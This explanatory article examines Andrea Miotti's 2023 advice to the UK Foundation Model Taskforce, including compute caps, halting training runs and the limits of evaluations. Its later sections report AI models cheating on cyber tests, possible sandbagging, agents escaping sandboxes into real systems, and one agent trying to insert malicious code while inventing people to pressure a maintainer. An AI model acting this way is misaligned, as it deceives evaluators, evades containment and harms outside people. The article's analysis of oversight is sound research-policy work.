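# Andrea Miotti's 2023 "Priorities for the UK Foundation Models Taskforce" and compute caps

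## The taskforce, the post and its first readers

*Priorities for the UK Foundation Models Taskforce* is a short policy proposal that Andrea Miotti published on 21 July 2023 on his employer's website and on LessWrong, an online forum about rationality and the risks of AI. In it he advised a new British government body, the Foundation Model Taskforce, on how to use its position and its £100 million. His most far-reaching idea was a compute cap, a legal ban on training AI systems with more than a stated amount of computation.

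At the time, Miotti worked at Conjecture, a London company that researches ways to keep powerful AI under control. Axiotes and Bolland (2023) described it as the largest AI safety company in the UK, though Axiotes ran Conjecture's strategic communications and Miotti thanked him for comments on the post. Miotti now directs ControlAI, a campaigning organisation he founded.

A training run is the computation that produces an AI model from data. The developer feeds in examples and repeatedly adjusts the model's internal numbers to improve its outputs. Compute is the computing power needed to train or run a model. Engineers measure the size of a training run in floating-point operations, or FLOP, each of which is one step of arithmetic, such as a multiplication. The figure is a total for the whole run, not a speed. A frontier model is a general-purpose model at or near the highest capability of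 its time. Ian Hogarth, the taskforce's chair, put the price of one training run for such a model at $100 million in an interview for TIME's *Ian Hogarth* (2023).

### From British capability to AI safety

In December 2022 the AI Council, which advised ministers, urged them to work out quickly what foundation models meant for policy. Foundation models are the large systems, trained on huge amounts of text, images or other data, that power products like ChatGPT. The council wanted Britain to lead in the field and advances in it to improve people's lives. When the government later created the taskforce, its aim was not to restrain anyone.

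On 24 April 2023 the Prime Minister, Rishi Sunak, and the Technology Secretary, Michelle Donelan, announced £100 million of start-up funding for a Foundation Models Taskforce. The UK government's *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce* set out a plan to build "sovereign" British capability in "safe and reliable" foundation models. The money would go into model infrastructure and public service procurement, with the first public-service pilots due within six months. It came on top of about £900 million for a supercomputer and other research computing. Ministers based the taskforce on the COVID-19 Vaccine Taskforce and had it report directly to them. They stressed safety, but largely as a condition of growth, arguing that people and businesses would adopt the technology only if they trusted it.

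Eight weeks later, the emphasis had shifted towards safety. On 18 June, the UK government's *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK's AI Foundation Model Taskforce* named Hogarth as chair and made safety research "a key focus" in the run-up to a global AI safety summit that Britain would host that autumn. The taskforce would study the risks of AI and inform work on international safety standards. AI companies had promised it early or priority access to their models. TIME identified the companies as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Its reporter asked Hogarth two months later what access the government had obtained, but he declined to give details.

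Hogarth described the budget without mentioning industrial policy. "We have £100m to spend on AI safety," he wrote in a public call for recruits, which *UK Foundation Model Task Force Expression of Interest* reproduces.

In *What's the rush*, the legal scholar Sanchez-Graells compared the April and June announcements and asked whether the taskforce was meant to develop national capability and pilot AI in public services, or to research safety, and whether there was money for both. He also objected to a body with £100 million collecting expressions of interest through an online form that its chair had advertised on Twitter. On LessWrong, one reader suspected that most of the money would go into scaling up AI systems and that "safety" in the announcement had little to do with catastrophe. Others answered that the sum was small compared with private investment, and that both Hogarth and Matt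 Clifford, who was advising ministers on the taskforce, had spoken publicly about the danger of catastrophe.

The suspicion had some basis in the documents. Even the June announcement spoke of "seizing the extraordinary opportunities" of the technology, so ministers had added safety as a priority without dropping the old one. Miotti wrote as if safety were the taskforce's settled purpose. He described the taskforce in his first sentence as "focused on AI safety", and his recommendations make sense only for a taskforce with that focus.

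### Hogarth's essay and the "Island"

Miotti had good reason to expect the taskforce's chair to be sympathetic. In April, two months before his appointment, Hogarth had published an essay in the *Financial Times* titled "We must slow down the race to God-like AI". He was an unusual person to write it, having invested in more than 50 AI companies and co-written an annual report on the state of the field. By "God-like AI" he meant a system beyond human control or understanding that could "usher in the obsolescence or destruction of the human race". According to Longreads' *We Must Slow Down the Race to God-Like AI* (2023), he urged companies to put more into alignment research (work on making AI systems pursue what people want), to cooperate instead of racing and to accept some government oversight.

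Part of his case rested on an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell. In it, the United Nations asks a very capable AI to make the oceans less acidic. Knowing that a badly specified goal is dangerous, it requires that the by-products be non-toxic and that no fish be harmed. The AI devises a self-multiplying catalyst that meets every condition, but the reaction uses up a quarter of the oxygen in the atmosphere and everyone suffocates. The example shows that a list of precautions doesn't protect against dangers its writers didn't think of. It doesn't show how likely such a failure is, or address doubts that anyone would give an AI that much unsupervised power.

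Hogarth's remedy, the "Island", was something of a thought experiment. Researchers who wanted to build God-like AI would do it only inside a sealed and heavily guarded facility, and governments would outlaw all other attempts. A system could be released commercially only once its makers had proved it safe. He cited CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva that European governments fund jointly, as a precedent for taking the profit motive out of risky research.

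Miotti took up the Island proposal by name, and Conjecture's *Priorities for the UK Foundation Models Taskforce* (2023) ends with a link to the essay. So to some extent he was asking the chair of the taskforce to carry out the chair's own proposal.

### What Miotti recommended

Miotti sorted his advice under three headings: communication and education about AI risk, international coordination, and regulation and monitoring. Under regulation and monitoring, he argued that tests alone cannot certify a model as safe, asked for powers to audit companies and halt training runs, and proposed two compute thresholds, one for oversight and a higher one for prohibition. By contrast, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, had advised the taskforce two weeks earlier to concentrate on evaluating frontier models. Miotti nevertheless suggested Clark's *What should the UK's £100 million Foundation Model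 Taskforce do?* (2023) as further reading.

The communication proposals required the least from the government. Taskforce experts would hold private briefings, workshops and closed-door question sessions for MPs, members of the House of Lords and senior civil servants, whose knowledge lagged behind a fast-moving field. They would also publish a bulletin on AI progress and risk every fortnight or month. The bulletin could start at once because the government already had a website for research and statistics.

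A dedicated site, ai.gov.uk, would follow. Miotti wanted it to resemble the government's COVID-19 dashboard, with regular updates on AI progress and a progress bar for each of the taskforce's main objectives. The comparison only partly holds, because the pandemic dashboard reported things that officials could count, such as cases, deaths and vaccinations. A progress bar works for an objective like "brief every member of the science committee", but it means very little for "make frontier AI controllable", since nobody knows how much work remains.

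The most original item on the site would have been a monthly report on the safety plans of AI companies. To compile it, the taskforce would send each frontier company an official questionnaire with three subjects:

- the company's own estimate of the risk that its AI development causes human extinction;
- when it expects powerful and autonomous AI systems to exist;
- how it plans to develop and deploy frontier models safely.

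Answering would be voluntary. If a company didn't answer, the taskforce could leave the entry blank, or its experts could fill it in with a "best guess" or the most relevant public information. A blank next to a company's name under the heading of extinction risk on a government website would put mild pressure on the company without any effort from the taskforce. A best guess would remove that pressure, and civil servants would be publishing an extinction estimate on behalf of a firm that never gave one. Filling in an entry on safety plans would do much less harm, since companies publish documents that experts can summarise.

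The answers could have shown whether a company's leaders believed that their own product might kill everyone and, if so, what they proposed to do about it. Parliament could reasonably want that on the record, even though the estimates would not measure the risk itself. There was no agreed method for arriving at such a number, and two companies with much the same view of the evidence could report 1% and 10%.

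Miotti also suggested what the taskforce should tell the public through press conferences, editorials and posts on its website. It would say that frontier developers were working towards autonomous, superhuman, general agents and not merely better chatbots, that no one fully understood how the systems worked or how to control them, and that consensus on "societal-scale risk" was growing and the government would respond seriously. The taskforce would have been arguing a case as well as informing people, and that case was contested in mid-2023. Sanchez-Graells, for example, attributed the Prime Minister's new interest in the subject to a "doomer" narrative that the head of OpenAI and others were spreading. The taskforce's bulletins would have had to separate reporting from advocacy to be useful to readers who did not already agree.

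### How far the post is about extinction

The post mentions extinction only once, in the questionnaire, as something for companies to estimate, and never uses the word "existential", though Hogarth's language and the company Miotti worked for might lead a reader to expect more. Miotti's general case is about control. He called "keeping humanity in control of a future with increasingly powerful AIs" the greatest governance challenge of the time. This claim is broader than one about extinction and easier to accept, since someone who thinks extinction very unlikely can still object to private firms building systems that no one knows how to restrict. It is also less precise, because people can lose control of a technology to many different degrees, and the danger would have to be fairly grave to justify prohibiting large training runs.

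Miotti was more direct about existential risk elsewhere. By October he had co-written *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023), which mentions it in the first sentence. He may have chosen milder wording in July to suit his audience.

### A "CERN for AI"

Miotti proposed that the taskforce help the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office set up new international institutions. The "ambitious goal" was a CERN for AI along the lines of Hogarth's Island. It would be a highly secure facility, backed and supervised by several governments, that would take research on powerful, autonomous AI away from private firms.

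Other people used the phrase "CERN for AI" for much gentler schemes. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) describes one that could supply computing power to any large research project, or work on public goods such as clean energy and medicine. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023), published in the same month as Miotti's post, outlines a joint safety project with its own compute and engineers. It would get access to models through agreements with the leading developers, who would go on building them. In Britain, the Tony Blair Institute, a think tank, wanted a national laboratory called Sentinel to test and control AI. Allied countries could join, and according to *Tony Blair Institute AI Safety Work*, the aim was for it to become an international regulator within five years. A later European version, CFG's *CERN for AI*, is as much about catching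 up with the United States and China as about safety.

All of these add an institution to the existing field. Miotti also wanted to take research away from companies, and the real CERN offers no precedent for that. Physicists work there because no single university could afford the accelerator, and no law stops a company from building its own. AI companies in 2023 could afford their own training runs and had strong commercial reasons to continue, so governments would have to forbid the research elsewhere in order to move it.

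There is a serious argument for centralising AI research, because a few guarded sites are easier to inspect than a dozen competing laboratories, and researchers without a product to launch can take their time. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* also lists as a possible benefit that consolidated development would be relatively easy to secure. But researchers working in one place are more likely to share the same mistakes, and a single site is an attractive target for theft. For Britain in 2023 the more immediate difficulty was that most of the leading companies were American, so the Foreign Office could argue for the transfer but could not relocate OpenAI's research itself. Miotti's post did not explain how governments would carry out the transfer. In October, Hausenloy and colleagues proposed a mechanism, a worldwide compute cap with the joint facility as the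 only exception, but explicitly left political feasibility aside.

His other, more modest international proposal was that the taskforce should guide and lend credibility to groups working on AI safety around the world, advise other governments, and help them set up their own taskforces. Miotti argued that it needed the freedom to speak to outsiders directly because it was "the top authority on AI risk". That was still a hope in July 2023, when the taskforce had had a chair for less than five weeks and had yet to build most of its expertise. But the proposal required no treaty or law, and other countries could copy a small team of researchers inside government far more easily than an Island.

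### Reception

The post did respectably on LessWrong, with 105 points in the list of later writings that link to *Compute Thresholds*, the more detailed proposal on which Miotti's two limits drew. In the same list, a catalogue of core AI safety problems from August has 161 points, and a broad review of safety research from November has 311. The post's score suggests approval from a community already inclined to agree, though it is not a count of approving readers, because LessWrong gives more weight to the votes of established members.

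Few of the first readers discussed the post's substance. One commenter found it far more interesting than most "government or quasi-government output" and thought a better title would have won it more attention. Miotti seems to have replied by asking for suggestions. The commenter eventually offered "UK seems to be taking a hard line on foundation model training", arguing that the existing title hid how much the UK's proposal differed from what the AI companies had negotiated with the United States. The commenter probably meant the voluntary commitments that the White House had announced on the day Miotti published the post.

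Miotti, a Conjecture employee, was asking the British government to adopt a position it had not taken. The commenter appears to have mistaken his post for the government's own plan, which is understandable because the post's title and style would suit an official document.

No minister, official or newspaper appears to have responded to the post in public. The closest thing to a response, though an indirect one, is Hogarth's interview with TIME, published in September after the taskforce had been renamed the Frontier AI Taskforce. He said his team would put research into near-term risks first, and mentioned coding tools that could help people mount cyberattacks and AI that could make dangerous pathogens easier to design.

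## Testing, auditing and stopping training runs

The research Hogarth described to TIME would show the government what a model could do. Miotti also wanted the taskforce to be able to act on the findings, if necessary by stopping a training run before the model was finished. His post lists the steps in no particular order, but a developer would go through them in a fairly clear sequence.

### From risk assessment to termination

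A company planning a large new model would begin with a risk assessment, which estimates the danger from the plan alone. Evaluations, which test what a model can do or how it behaves, require an existing model, so they come too late to inform the decision to start training. The taskforce would also audit the company's development procedures, research practices and plans for future training runs. Miotti did not specify who would write the risk assessment or how much risk would be too much.

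The company would then register any run above a set size, measured in FLOP. During the run, the taskforce would collect information from both the company and its cloud provider. It could detect under-reporting by comparing the company's reports with the provider's records. This check isn't possible when a company trains in its own data centre.

The developer would periodically test a checkpoint, a saved copy of the partly trained model, and continue training only if it passed. If it failed "certain evaluations", the taskforce would terminate the run. Miotti didn't name the evaluations or define a failing result. This is a serious gap, because a dangerous ability can also be useful. The ability to find software flaws, for instance, helps people repair them as well as exploit them.

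Much of this could be done without a new law, because a company can agree to share its risk assessment and let officials test its checkpoints. But a duty to register, a right to inspect a company that refuses entry and a power to end a run against the developer's wishes would all need a statute. Miotti used the word "statutory" for inspections and for the ability to "request a halt". He presumably meant a power to order a halt, since anyone can request one. He also asked the taskforce to commit publicly to terminating runs that failed, but in July 2023 it had no legal power to terminate them.

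Parliament also could not easily enforce rules on a data centre in another country. Miotti tied registration to companies "wishing to operate in the UK", so the penalty for refusing would presumably be the loss of British customers. That might persuade a company to register, but it is much less clear that it would persuade one to abandon a $100 million training run.

The government's white paper on AI regulation had already mentioned possible "statutory reporting requirements for models over a certain size". Mulani and Whittlestone quoted this passage in *Proposing a Foundation Model Information-Sharing Regime for the UK*, but they preferred a voluntary pilot, in which companies would report their compute and test results, ideally at least a month before training and again a month before release. One of their worries was that companies might stop running tests that could reveal risks, so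 they suggested giving assurances about how officials would use the results. This worry applies more strongly to Miotti's plan, because a bad result could stop the whole training run. Companies would have strong reason to test less rigorously, so outsiders would have to choose the tests and probably run them too.

### What a clean result is worth

Miotti wanted these powers partly because he thought evaluations could not certify a model as safe. Evaluators look for dangerous capabilities mostly by prompting a model repeatedly, in different ways. They find only the capabilities that their prompts happen to bring out in one environment, and can't tell how many others they have missed. He concluded that evaluations, "whether positive or negative, only indicate an absence of evidence".

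This is wrong about positive results, because a model that breaks into a test network has shown that it can break into that network. But a positive result can mislead if the model cheated, since reaching the answer by a shortcut doesn't show the skill that the test was supposed to measure. In July 2026 the AI Security Institute (AISI), which grew out of the taskforce, reported cheating in all of its evaluations of cyber capability. Evaluators have to read the record of a model's work to find out whether it took a shortcut.

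Miotti was closer to the truth about negative results, but his claim is still too strong. Suppose evaluators put the chance that a new model has a dangerous capability at 30%. Their test finds the capability in 80% of the models that have it, and never reports it in a model that doesn't. Of 100 such models, 30 have the capability, and the test misses 6 of them. The other 70 also test clean. So 6 of the 76 clean results are wrong, and a clean result lowers the chance that a model has the capability from 30% to about 8%.

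A test that finds the capability only 30% of the time misses 21 of the 30 dangerous models. Then 21 of 91 clean results are wrong, so a model that, according to the test, lacks the capability still has about a 23% chance of having it. A clean result is evidence of absence in both cases, but in the second it is very weak evidence. To bring the chance down to 1%, the test would have to catch nearly 98% of dangerous models. Miotti's practical conclusion therefore holds despite the flaw in his reasoning, at least for capabilities so harmful that an 8% chance is unacceptable.

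Evaluators rarely know their detection rate, because measuring it would require models that they already knew to have the capability. AISI's work since then offers several reasons to think the rate can be low. Standard evaluations limit how much compute an AI agent (a model that carries out a task over many steps) may use, and AISI found that raising the limit changes the capability it measures. A model that looks harmless in a standard evaluation may therefore not be harmless when given more compute.

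Results also go out of date within the life of a single model. In May 2026, AISI reported that a newer checkpoint of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had completed "Cooling Tower", a simulated attack on an industrial control system, in 3 of 10 attempts. No model had completed it before. This is a good argument for testing repeatedly, as Miotti proposed, though it also means that passing at one checkpoint is weak evidence that the next will pass.

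A model may also recognise that it is being tested and hide what it can do, which researchers call sandbagging. In April 2026 AISI described placing an agent in a sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment, and trying to conceal where it was. The agent still worked out the institute's name and the identity of a staff member. This doesn't show that the agent would have hidden its capabilities, but if some capable models do, tests will be least likely to detect capabilities in the models that most need testing.

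### Clark's order of work

Clark shared Miotti's low opinion of the available evaluations. He called them "hard, poorly understood, and relatively underdeveloped", and compared running them to a scene in *The Simpsons* in which a man keeps stepping on rakes. But unlike Miotti, he concluded that the taskforce should spend its effort on improving them.

Clark's first priority was for the taskforce to be able to put any prompt to any frontier model. He thought it would achieve nothing useful otherwise. His next priority was new tests for misuse and for misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developers did not intend). He ranked ideas for regulation lower, to follow once the testing had succeeded. He reasoned that a government that can measure the things it cares about is better placed to write rules about them, and that proposing regulation is "one good way to make a ton of enemies" within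 government. He thought even failed attempts at testing would be instructive, because in his experience policymakers assumed that good tests already existed.

Anthropic, which employed Clark, would have been subject to Miotti's audits, so there is reason for some caution about Clark's advice to leave regulation until later. But he wrote in a personal capacity, while on paternity leave, and warned that companies were likely to capture their regulators. He also imagined a government allowing a release only if its own experts could test the model first. The government would control only the release, so the company could still train whatever it liked.

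Each plan has a weakness where the other is strong. Clark had no answer for the case in which models become dangerous before the tests become good. Miotti did, but his answer gave officials the power to end very expensive projects on the strength of tests that both men considered poor. Some harmless runs would have ended and some dangerous ones would have continued. (Miotti's reading list also included advice to the taskforce from Siméon Campos.)

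The government chose an approach much closer to Clark's. In its first progress report, the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) described its mission as building a research team "that can evaluate risk at the frontier of AI". It argued that a neutral third party had to develop the tests, because otherwise companies would be "marking their own homework".

### What AISI's evaluations have found

The measurement work has gone well. By December 2025 AISI had studied more than 30 frontier systems, and its *Frontier AI Trends Report* put the doubling time for performance in some areas at eight months. Progress in cyber security soon appeared faster than that. AISI tracks the length of cyber tasks that models can complete with 80% reliability, measured by the time a human expert would need. According to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, AISI estimated in November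 2025 that this length was doubling every 8 months, and by February 2026 it had cut the estimate to 4.7 months. Models released that spring also beat the new trend.

AISI also builds cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for models to attack. The early ones were small and undefended, and the model started with a foothold in the network. The latest, Zero Energy, imitates the network of a company that does sensitive research. Its designers followed much of the usual advice on cyber defence and left no deliberate way in. On 1 December 2026, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* announced that two OpenAI models had taken control of the protected research systems without human help.

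Constantin (2026) reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished. An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time. A typical successful run by GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168. AISI had spent five months designing, building and securing the test range, and its chief executive, Henry de Zoete, said he had expected it "to hold for a lot longer". Miotti's checkpoints would need a steady supply of tests that models cannot yet pass, and evaluators may struggle to write them fast enough.

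*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) lists many caveats from AISI. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, and no human defenders were watching the network. The network was small, ran without the latest security updates and lacked the cloud services that most organisations rely on. A configuration mistake also gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. So the result doesn't establish that the models could do the same to a well-defended real company. However, AISI also noted that larger budgets, better supporting software or a human guide could improve the models' performance, and it did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker.

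The absence of safeguards offers only limited reassurance, because safeguards can be defeated. When AISI tested those of an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.5, its researchers took six hours to develop a technique that defeated them on every malicious cyber request they tried. OpenAI then updated its defences, but The Decoder reports that a configuration problem prevented AISI from verifying how well the final version held up.

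AISI tested a version of GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November, before its release. OpenAI launched the model later that month, with safeguards in place, and rated its cyber capability "Critical", a rating that AISI's results support. The evaluation thus found a dangerous capability before the model went on sale, but Miotti had called evaluations without the power to stop training "a policy measure with no teeth". AISI's role was to measure the model, and whether anyone should have stopped it is a separate question.

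### Danger before release

Miotti wanted power over training because a ban on release leaves the developer with the finished model. Someone could leak or steal it, and the company could use it internally or release it in another country. He thought the simplest protection was to prevent the company from building a dangerous system.

In 2023 this was mostly an argument about what might happen, but in 2026 several developers disclosed that models under test had entered real outside systems. Anthropic described four such incidents, all in cyber security exercises of a kind it regularly runs before release. The instructions said the models had no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them. One model was an early checkpoint and another was an internal research model. In July, an OpenAI test agent had broken out of its sandbox and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company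 that hosts AI models. McKerchar, in *When AI doesn’t know the target is real*, regards that case as mainly a failure of containment.

AISI had an incident of its own that month, after deliberately giving models internet access. AISI's *Incident Report* counts 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs, 17 of them by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. In the most serious case, an agent tried to slip malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to pressure the volunteer who had to approve it, but the volunteer refused. AISI found no resulting real-world harm, but it cannot say how likely such behaviour is elsewhere, or when the agent understood that its actions were real. Two of the 19 actions came from GPT-5.6 Sol, which failed every attempt at Zero Energy, so failing a hard capability test does not rule out unauthorised behaviour.

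These cases support Miotti's general point that a model can do damage before it is released, but they are not examples of the dangers he listed, since nobody leaked or stole a model. The models got out during evaluations, in one case the evaluation of a checkpoint, so his remedy of requiring more tests on unfinished models would create more such occasions unless the test environments were secure. Anthropic believes that proper isolation from the internet would have prevented all four of its incidents.

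A power to halt also helps only once someone notices a problem. The agents in AISI's runs had been misbehaving since 25 July, but the alarm wasn't raised until 28 July. AISI then stopped the runs within about an hour. Anthropic didn't find one of its incidents, which dated from January, until August.

The incidents do, however, confirm Miotti's view of the limits of testing almost exactly. Anthropic acknowledged that its pre-release auditing "did not warn us" of misalignment this severe. It had never run a test that had no permitted solution and mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality. It has since built one, in which Mythos 5 took severely harmful actions about 80% of the time and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. These figures are hard to interpret, because the newer models did harm only after stating that their surroundings were simulated, which was true. Anthropic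 expects that its tests have other gaps, and says it supports "pacing frontier AI development" partly because representative tests are hard to build.

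## The compute cap: two thresholds, how they would be measured, and whether they would work

Officials can apply a compute cap without testing the model. A developer knows in advance roughly how many FLOP a training run will take, so the government can refuse permission before the run starts. That made a cap attractive to someone with Miotti's low opinion of evaluations.

In the Conjecture post he asked for two limits. At or above the lower one, the Frontier Threshold, a developer would have to accept closer monitoring, strict reporting and regular audits. At or above the higher one, the Horizon Threshold, the law would prohibit training by default. Other regulators would still oversee smaller models, so most AI research would carry on as before. The government could relax or lift the ban if it saw good evidence and credible plans for predicting and controlling what AI systems can do. It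 could also lower both thresholds as algorithmic progress reduced the compute needed to reach a given capability.

Miotti didn't put a number on either threshold, though the effect of a cap depends almost entirely on where it is set. A cap of 10^23 FLOP (a 1 followed by 23 zeros) would have outlawed a repeat of GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, while a cap of 10^27 wouldn't have stopped anyone in 2023. For the details, he linked to a set of rules by David Dalrymple, an AI safety researcher.

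### Dalrymple's rules

Dalrymple wanted to prevent what he called a "lab leak", an accident during a training run. Under *Compute Thresholds*, state or international inspectors independent of the developer would oversee every run above the Frontier Threshold. They would test the model at intervals, using a fixed share of the run's compute, and could pause the run if the model seemed to be getting too dangerous for the precautions in place. The developer could appeal. A run above the Horizon Threshold could go ahead only if a supermajority of an expert board found its safety case convincing and representatives of all participating countries agreed.

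Under Dalrymple's proposal, both thresholds would rise slightly every day on a fixed schedule. They would also drop quickly when researchers found a way to get more out of the same compute, provided a neutral international board voted for the cut. Miotti kept the cuts but left out the daily rise, which Dalrymple had included to avoid a sudden leap in capabilities at the end of a pause. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the compute used to train the largest models has grown about fivefold a year. If a government froze training for three years while companies kept buying chips at that pace, training compute could jump 125-fold when the freeze ended. An illustrative rise of 0.1% a day comes to 44% a year, so inspectors would encounter larger models gradually. But the thresholds would rise whether or not anyone had learned to control the models, whereas Miotti would relax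 the ban only after someone had.

Dalrymple also proposed counting compute in "standard FLOPs", each equal to one 8-bit multiplication. He weighted other multiplications by their precision, because less precise arithmetic takes fewer resources but does less for the model. A 4-bit multiplication would count as 0.7 standard FLOPs, a 16-bit one as 1.2 and a 64-bit one as 1.33, though he regarded these weights as negotiable.

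Suppose the Horizon Threshold is 10^24 FLOP. A company trains a base model with 8 × 10^23 16-bit operations, which count as 9.6 × 10^23 standard FLOP, just under the cap. Later it fine-tunes the model, which means training it further on more specialised data, with another 5 × 10^22 operations, which count as 6 × 10^22. The second run alone is 6% of the cap, but Dalrymple adds the compute of every ancestor model, so the total is 1.02 × 10^24 and the company needs an exemption.

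Without this rule, a developer could split one enormous run into a series of legal ones. The rule also counts the compute used to train any model that generated some of the training data, so it covers distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a large one. According to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, an early distilled model called DistilBERT kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with 3% of the training compute. Under Dalrymple's rule, the teacher's compute would be added to DistilBERT's own.

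The rule is too broad. Chatbots have written a good deal of the text now on the web, and a small developer who collects that text may have to count the compute of every model that helped produce it. Dalrymple offered a safe harbour only for data that provably existed before September 2021. The physicist Anthony Aguirre uses a similar count in *Keep the Future Human*, but stops including earlier models once a person has significantly changed the material. That is more workable, though regulators would have to decide what counts as a significant change.

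### From the post to a draft treaty

In October 2023, Hausenloy and colleagues put the Horizon Threshold at 10^24 FLOP in a footnote. They called the joint facility that would be exempt from the cap the Multinational AGI Consortium, or MAGIC. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks.) MAGIC would first try to build models that were about as capable as existing ones but provably safe, and only then move slowly to stronger ones. Outside MAGIC, member states would require cloud providers to block training runs above the limit. Hausenloy and colleagues argued that this needed no new domestic monitoring, because providers already track the size of runs for business reasons, but they conceded that compute could become a poor guide to capability as algorithms improved.

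Miotti wrote a fuller plan, *Taking control* (Miotti, 2025), for the AI safety summit that Britain hosted that November, though the posted version is dated 2025. *Taking control* kept MAGIC and the 10^24 cap and renamed the two limits the moratorium threshold and the danger threshold. It also added a rule of "affirmative safety" between the two thresholds, which would require the developer to prove that the risk of extinction was acceptably low, instead of leaving testers to prove that the model was dangerous. Evidence might include showing that the model could not deceive people on its own initiative, or that breaking its safeguards would cost more than $100,000. But Miotti acknowledged that experts "do not know how to show affirmative safety". Until they do, a regulator who applied the rule honestly would have to refuse everyone, and the danger threshold would become the real cap.

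Under Miotti's timetable, either the United States or Britain would first impose a national cap by executive order and build a "kill switch", a rehearsed procedure for halting training runs and withdrawing models. That country would then draft a treaty for a second summit six months after the first, and most major AI powers would sign it within twelve months. By November 2024, there was no treaty or national cap.

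*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) had already set out treaty text with a moratorium threshold of 10^24 FLOP, a danger threshold of 10^21, and a review in Geneva at least once a year. Two of its clauses would have caused problems. The first defines FLOP as 32-bit operations, but most large training runs use 16 bits or fewer, so a company could argue that most of its arithmetic didn't count. Dalrymple's weights avoid this problem. The second bans the "possession and use" of systems above the cap as well as their development, which, read literally, would have made GPT-4 illegal for the millions of people already using it.

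The danger threshold is also very low. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which campaigns for a halt to the most advanced AI development, estimates in *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* that a 10^24 run costs around a million dollars. A 10^21 run is a thousandth of that size and would cost about $1,000. Many university groups and small companies could afford that, which is hard to reconcile with Miotti's assurance in July that most AI research would be unaffected.

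### Why 10^24?

Miotti described 10^24 FLOP as around the size of ChatGPT. Outside researchers estimate that GPT-4, released in March 2023, took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, so the cap was about a twentieth the size of the largest known training run when he proposed it. They estimate that Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, or five hundred times the cap. A worldwide cap at 10^24 would therefore have kept new training runs well below the size already reached.

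In *Taking control*, Miotti gave several reasons for setting the cap at 10^24 FLOP. Better hardware had driven much of AI's progress, and GPT-4 had scored at the 90th percentile on the American bar exam. Leading figures at Google DeepMind and Anthropic thought human-level AI might be only a few years away. Algorithms kept improving, and the vast majority of AI development used far less compute than the cap allowed. These are reasons for a low cap, but they don't favour 10^24 over 10^23 or 10^25. GPT-4 exceeded the cap twentyfold without causing a catastrophe, which suggests a higher number unless one wants a wide margin for error.

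Miotti also reversed the consequences of setting the threshold wrong. He wrote that if it is too low, AGI could be developed outside MAGIC, and that if it is too high, safe development would be delayed. A cap that is too high lets dangerous runs through, and one that is too low blocks harmless ones. He repeated the mistake about low caps two paragraphs later. It is clearly a slip, because he argued for a strict limit in the rest of the paper, but an official who followed the sentence as written would raise the cap to be careful.

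MIRI proposes the same cap but admits more openly that nobody knows how much compute a superintelligence would take. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out a pact led by the United States and China that would prohibit training above 10^24 FLOP and require approval and monitoring from 10^22. MIRI calls the cap a gamble that 10^24 FLOP is too little to create a superintelligence with the algorithms and data that exist when the agreement begins, and argues that such deep uncertainty calls for caution. Unlike Miotti's treaty, the pact would let people keep using models from before the agreement.

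Miotti later moved away from 10^24. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) lists the limits in *A Narrow Path*, a plan by Miotti and colleagues, as a ban at 10^27 and licences from 10^25. The new ban is a thousand times higher than the old one and just above Grok 4's estimated training compute, so it comes closer to freezing the frontier of 2025 than to rolling it back.

### Duties and bans

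Governments have used compute thresholds to trigger duties rather than to cap training. The European Union's AI Act set one at 10^25 FLOP, above which developers must assess and reduce serious risks, among other obligations. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required companies to report to the government on training runs above 10^26 FLOP, until President Trump revoked it in January 2025. The law article *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* similarly treats thresholds as a way to identify the models that warrant regulators' attention.

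MIRI adapted its reasons for counting FLOP from *Training Compute Thresholds*, a 2025 report for the European Commission by Erben, Negele and colleagues. Compute roughly tracks capability and cost, developers can estimate it before training begins, and outsiders can check it. These are good reasons for using compute as a first filter. They are weaker reasons for a ban. If a harmless model crosses the European threshold, its developer must do some testing and paperwork, but a cap would forbid anyone to build it. MIRI responds that a limit on capability itself, like an evaluation, would come too late.

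### How fast a fixed cap weakens

The most serious objection to a cap is that algorithmic progress reduces the compute needed for a given capability. Epoch AI estimates that this requirement falls about tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the true rate is between twofold and fiftyfold. The table applies those rates to a cap of 10^24 FLOP left unchanged for three years.

| Yearly improvement | A legal run after three years matches an original run of | Cap needed to keep the original strictness |
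|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 8 × 10^24 | 1.25 × 10^23 |
| 10 times | 10^27 | 10^21 |
| 50 times | 1.25 × 10^29 | 8 × 10^18 |

At the middle rate, after three years the government would have to prohibit $1,000 training runs to keep the cap equally strict. If the cap were revised only at a yearly conference in Geneva, it would become ten times too loose between meetings. Dalrymple's rapid cuts would help when a single discovery caused the improvement, but Epoch AI thinks much of the gain comes from better data, and those gains build up gradually, without a single event for his board to vote on.

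These rates are uncertain. The older standard estimate was threefold a year, while MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimated 16 to 60 times a year for 2023 to 2025. Such estimates rely on benchmark scores, and developers can tune newer models to do well on benchmarks without improving them as much at other work.

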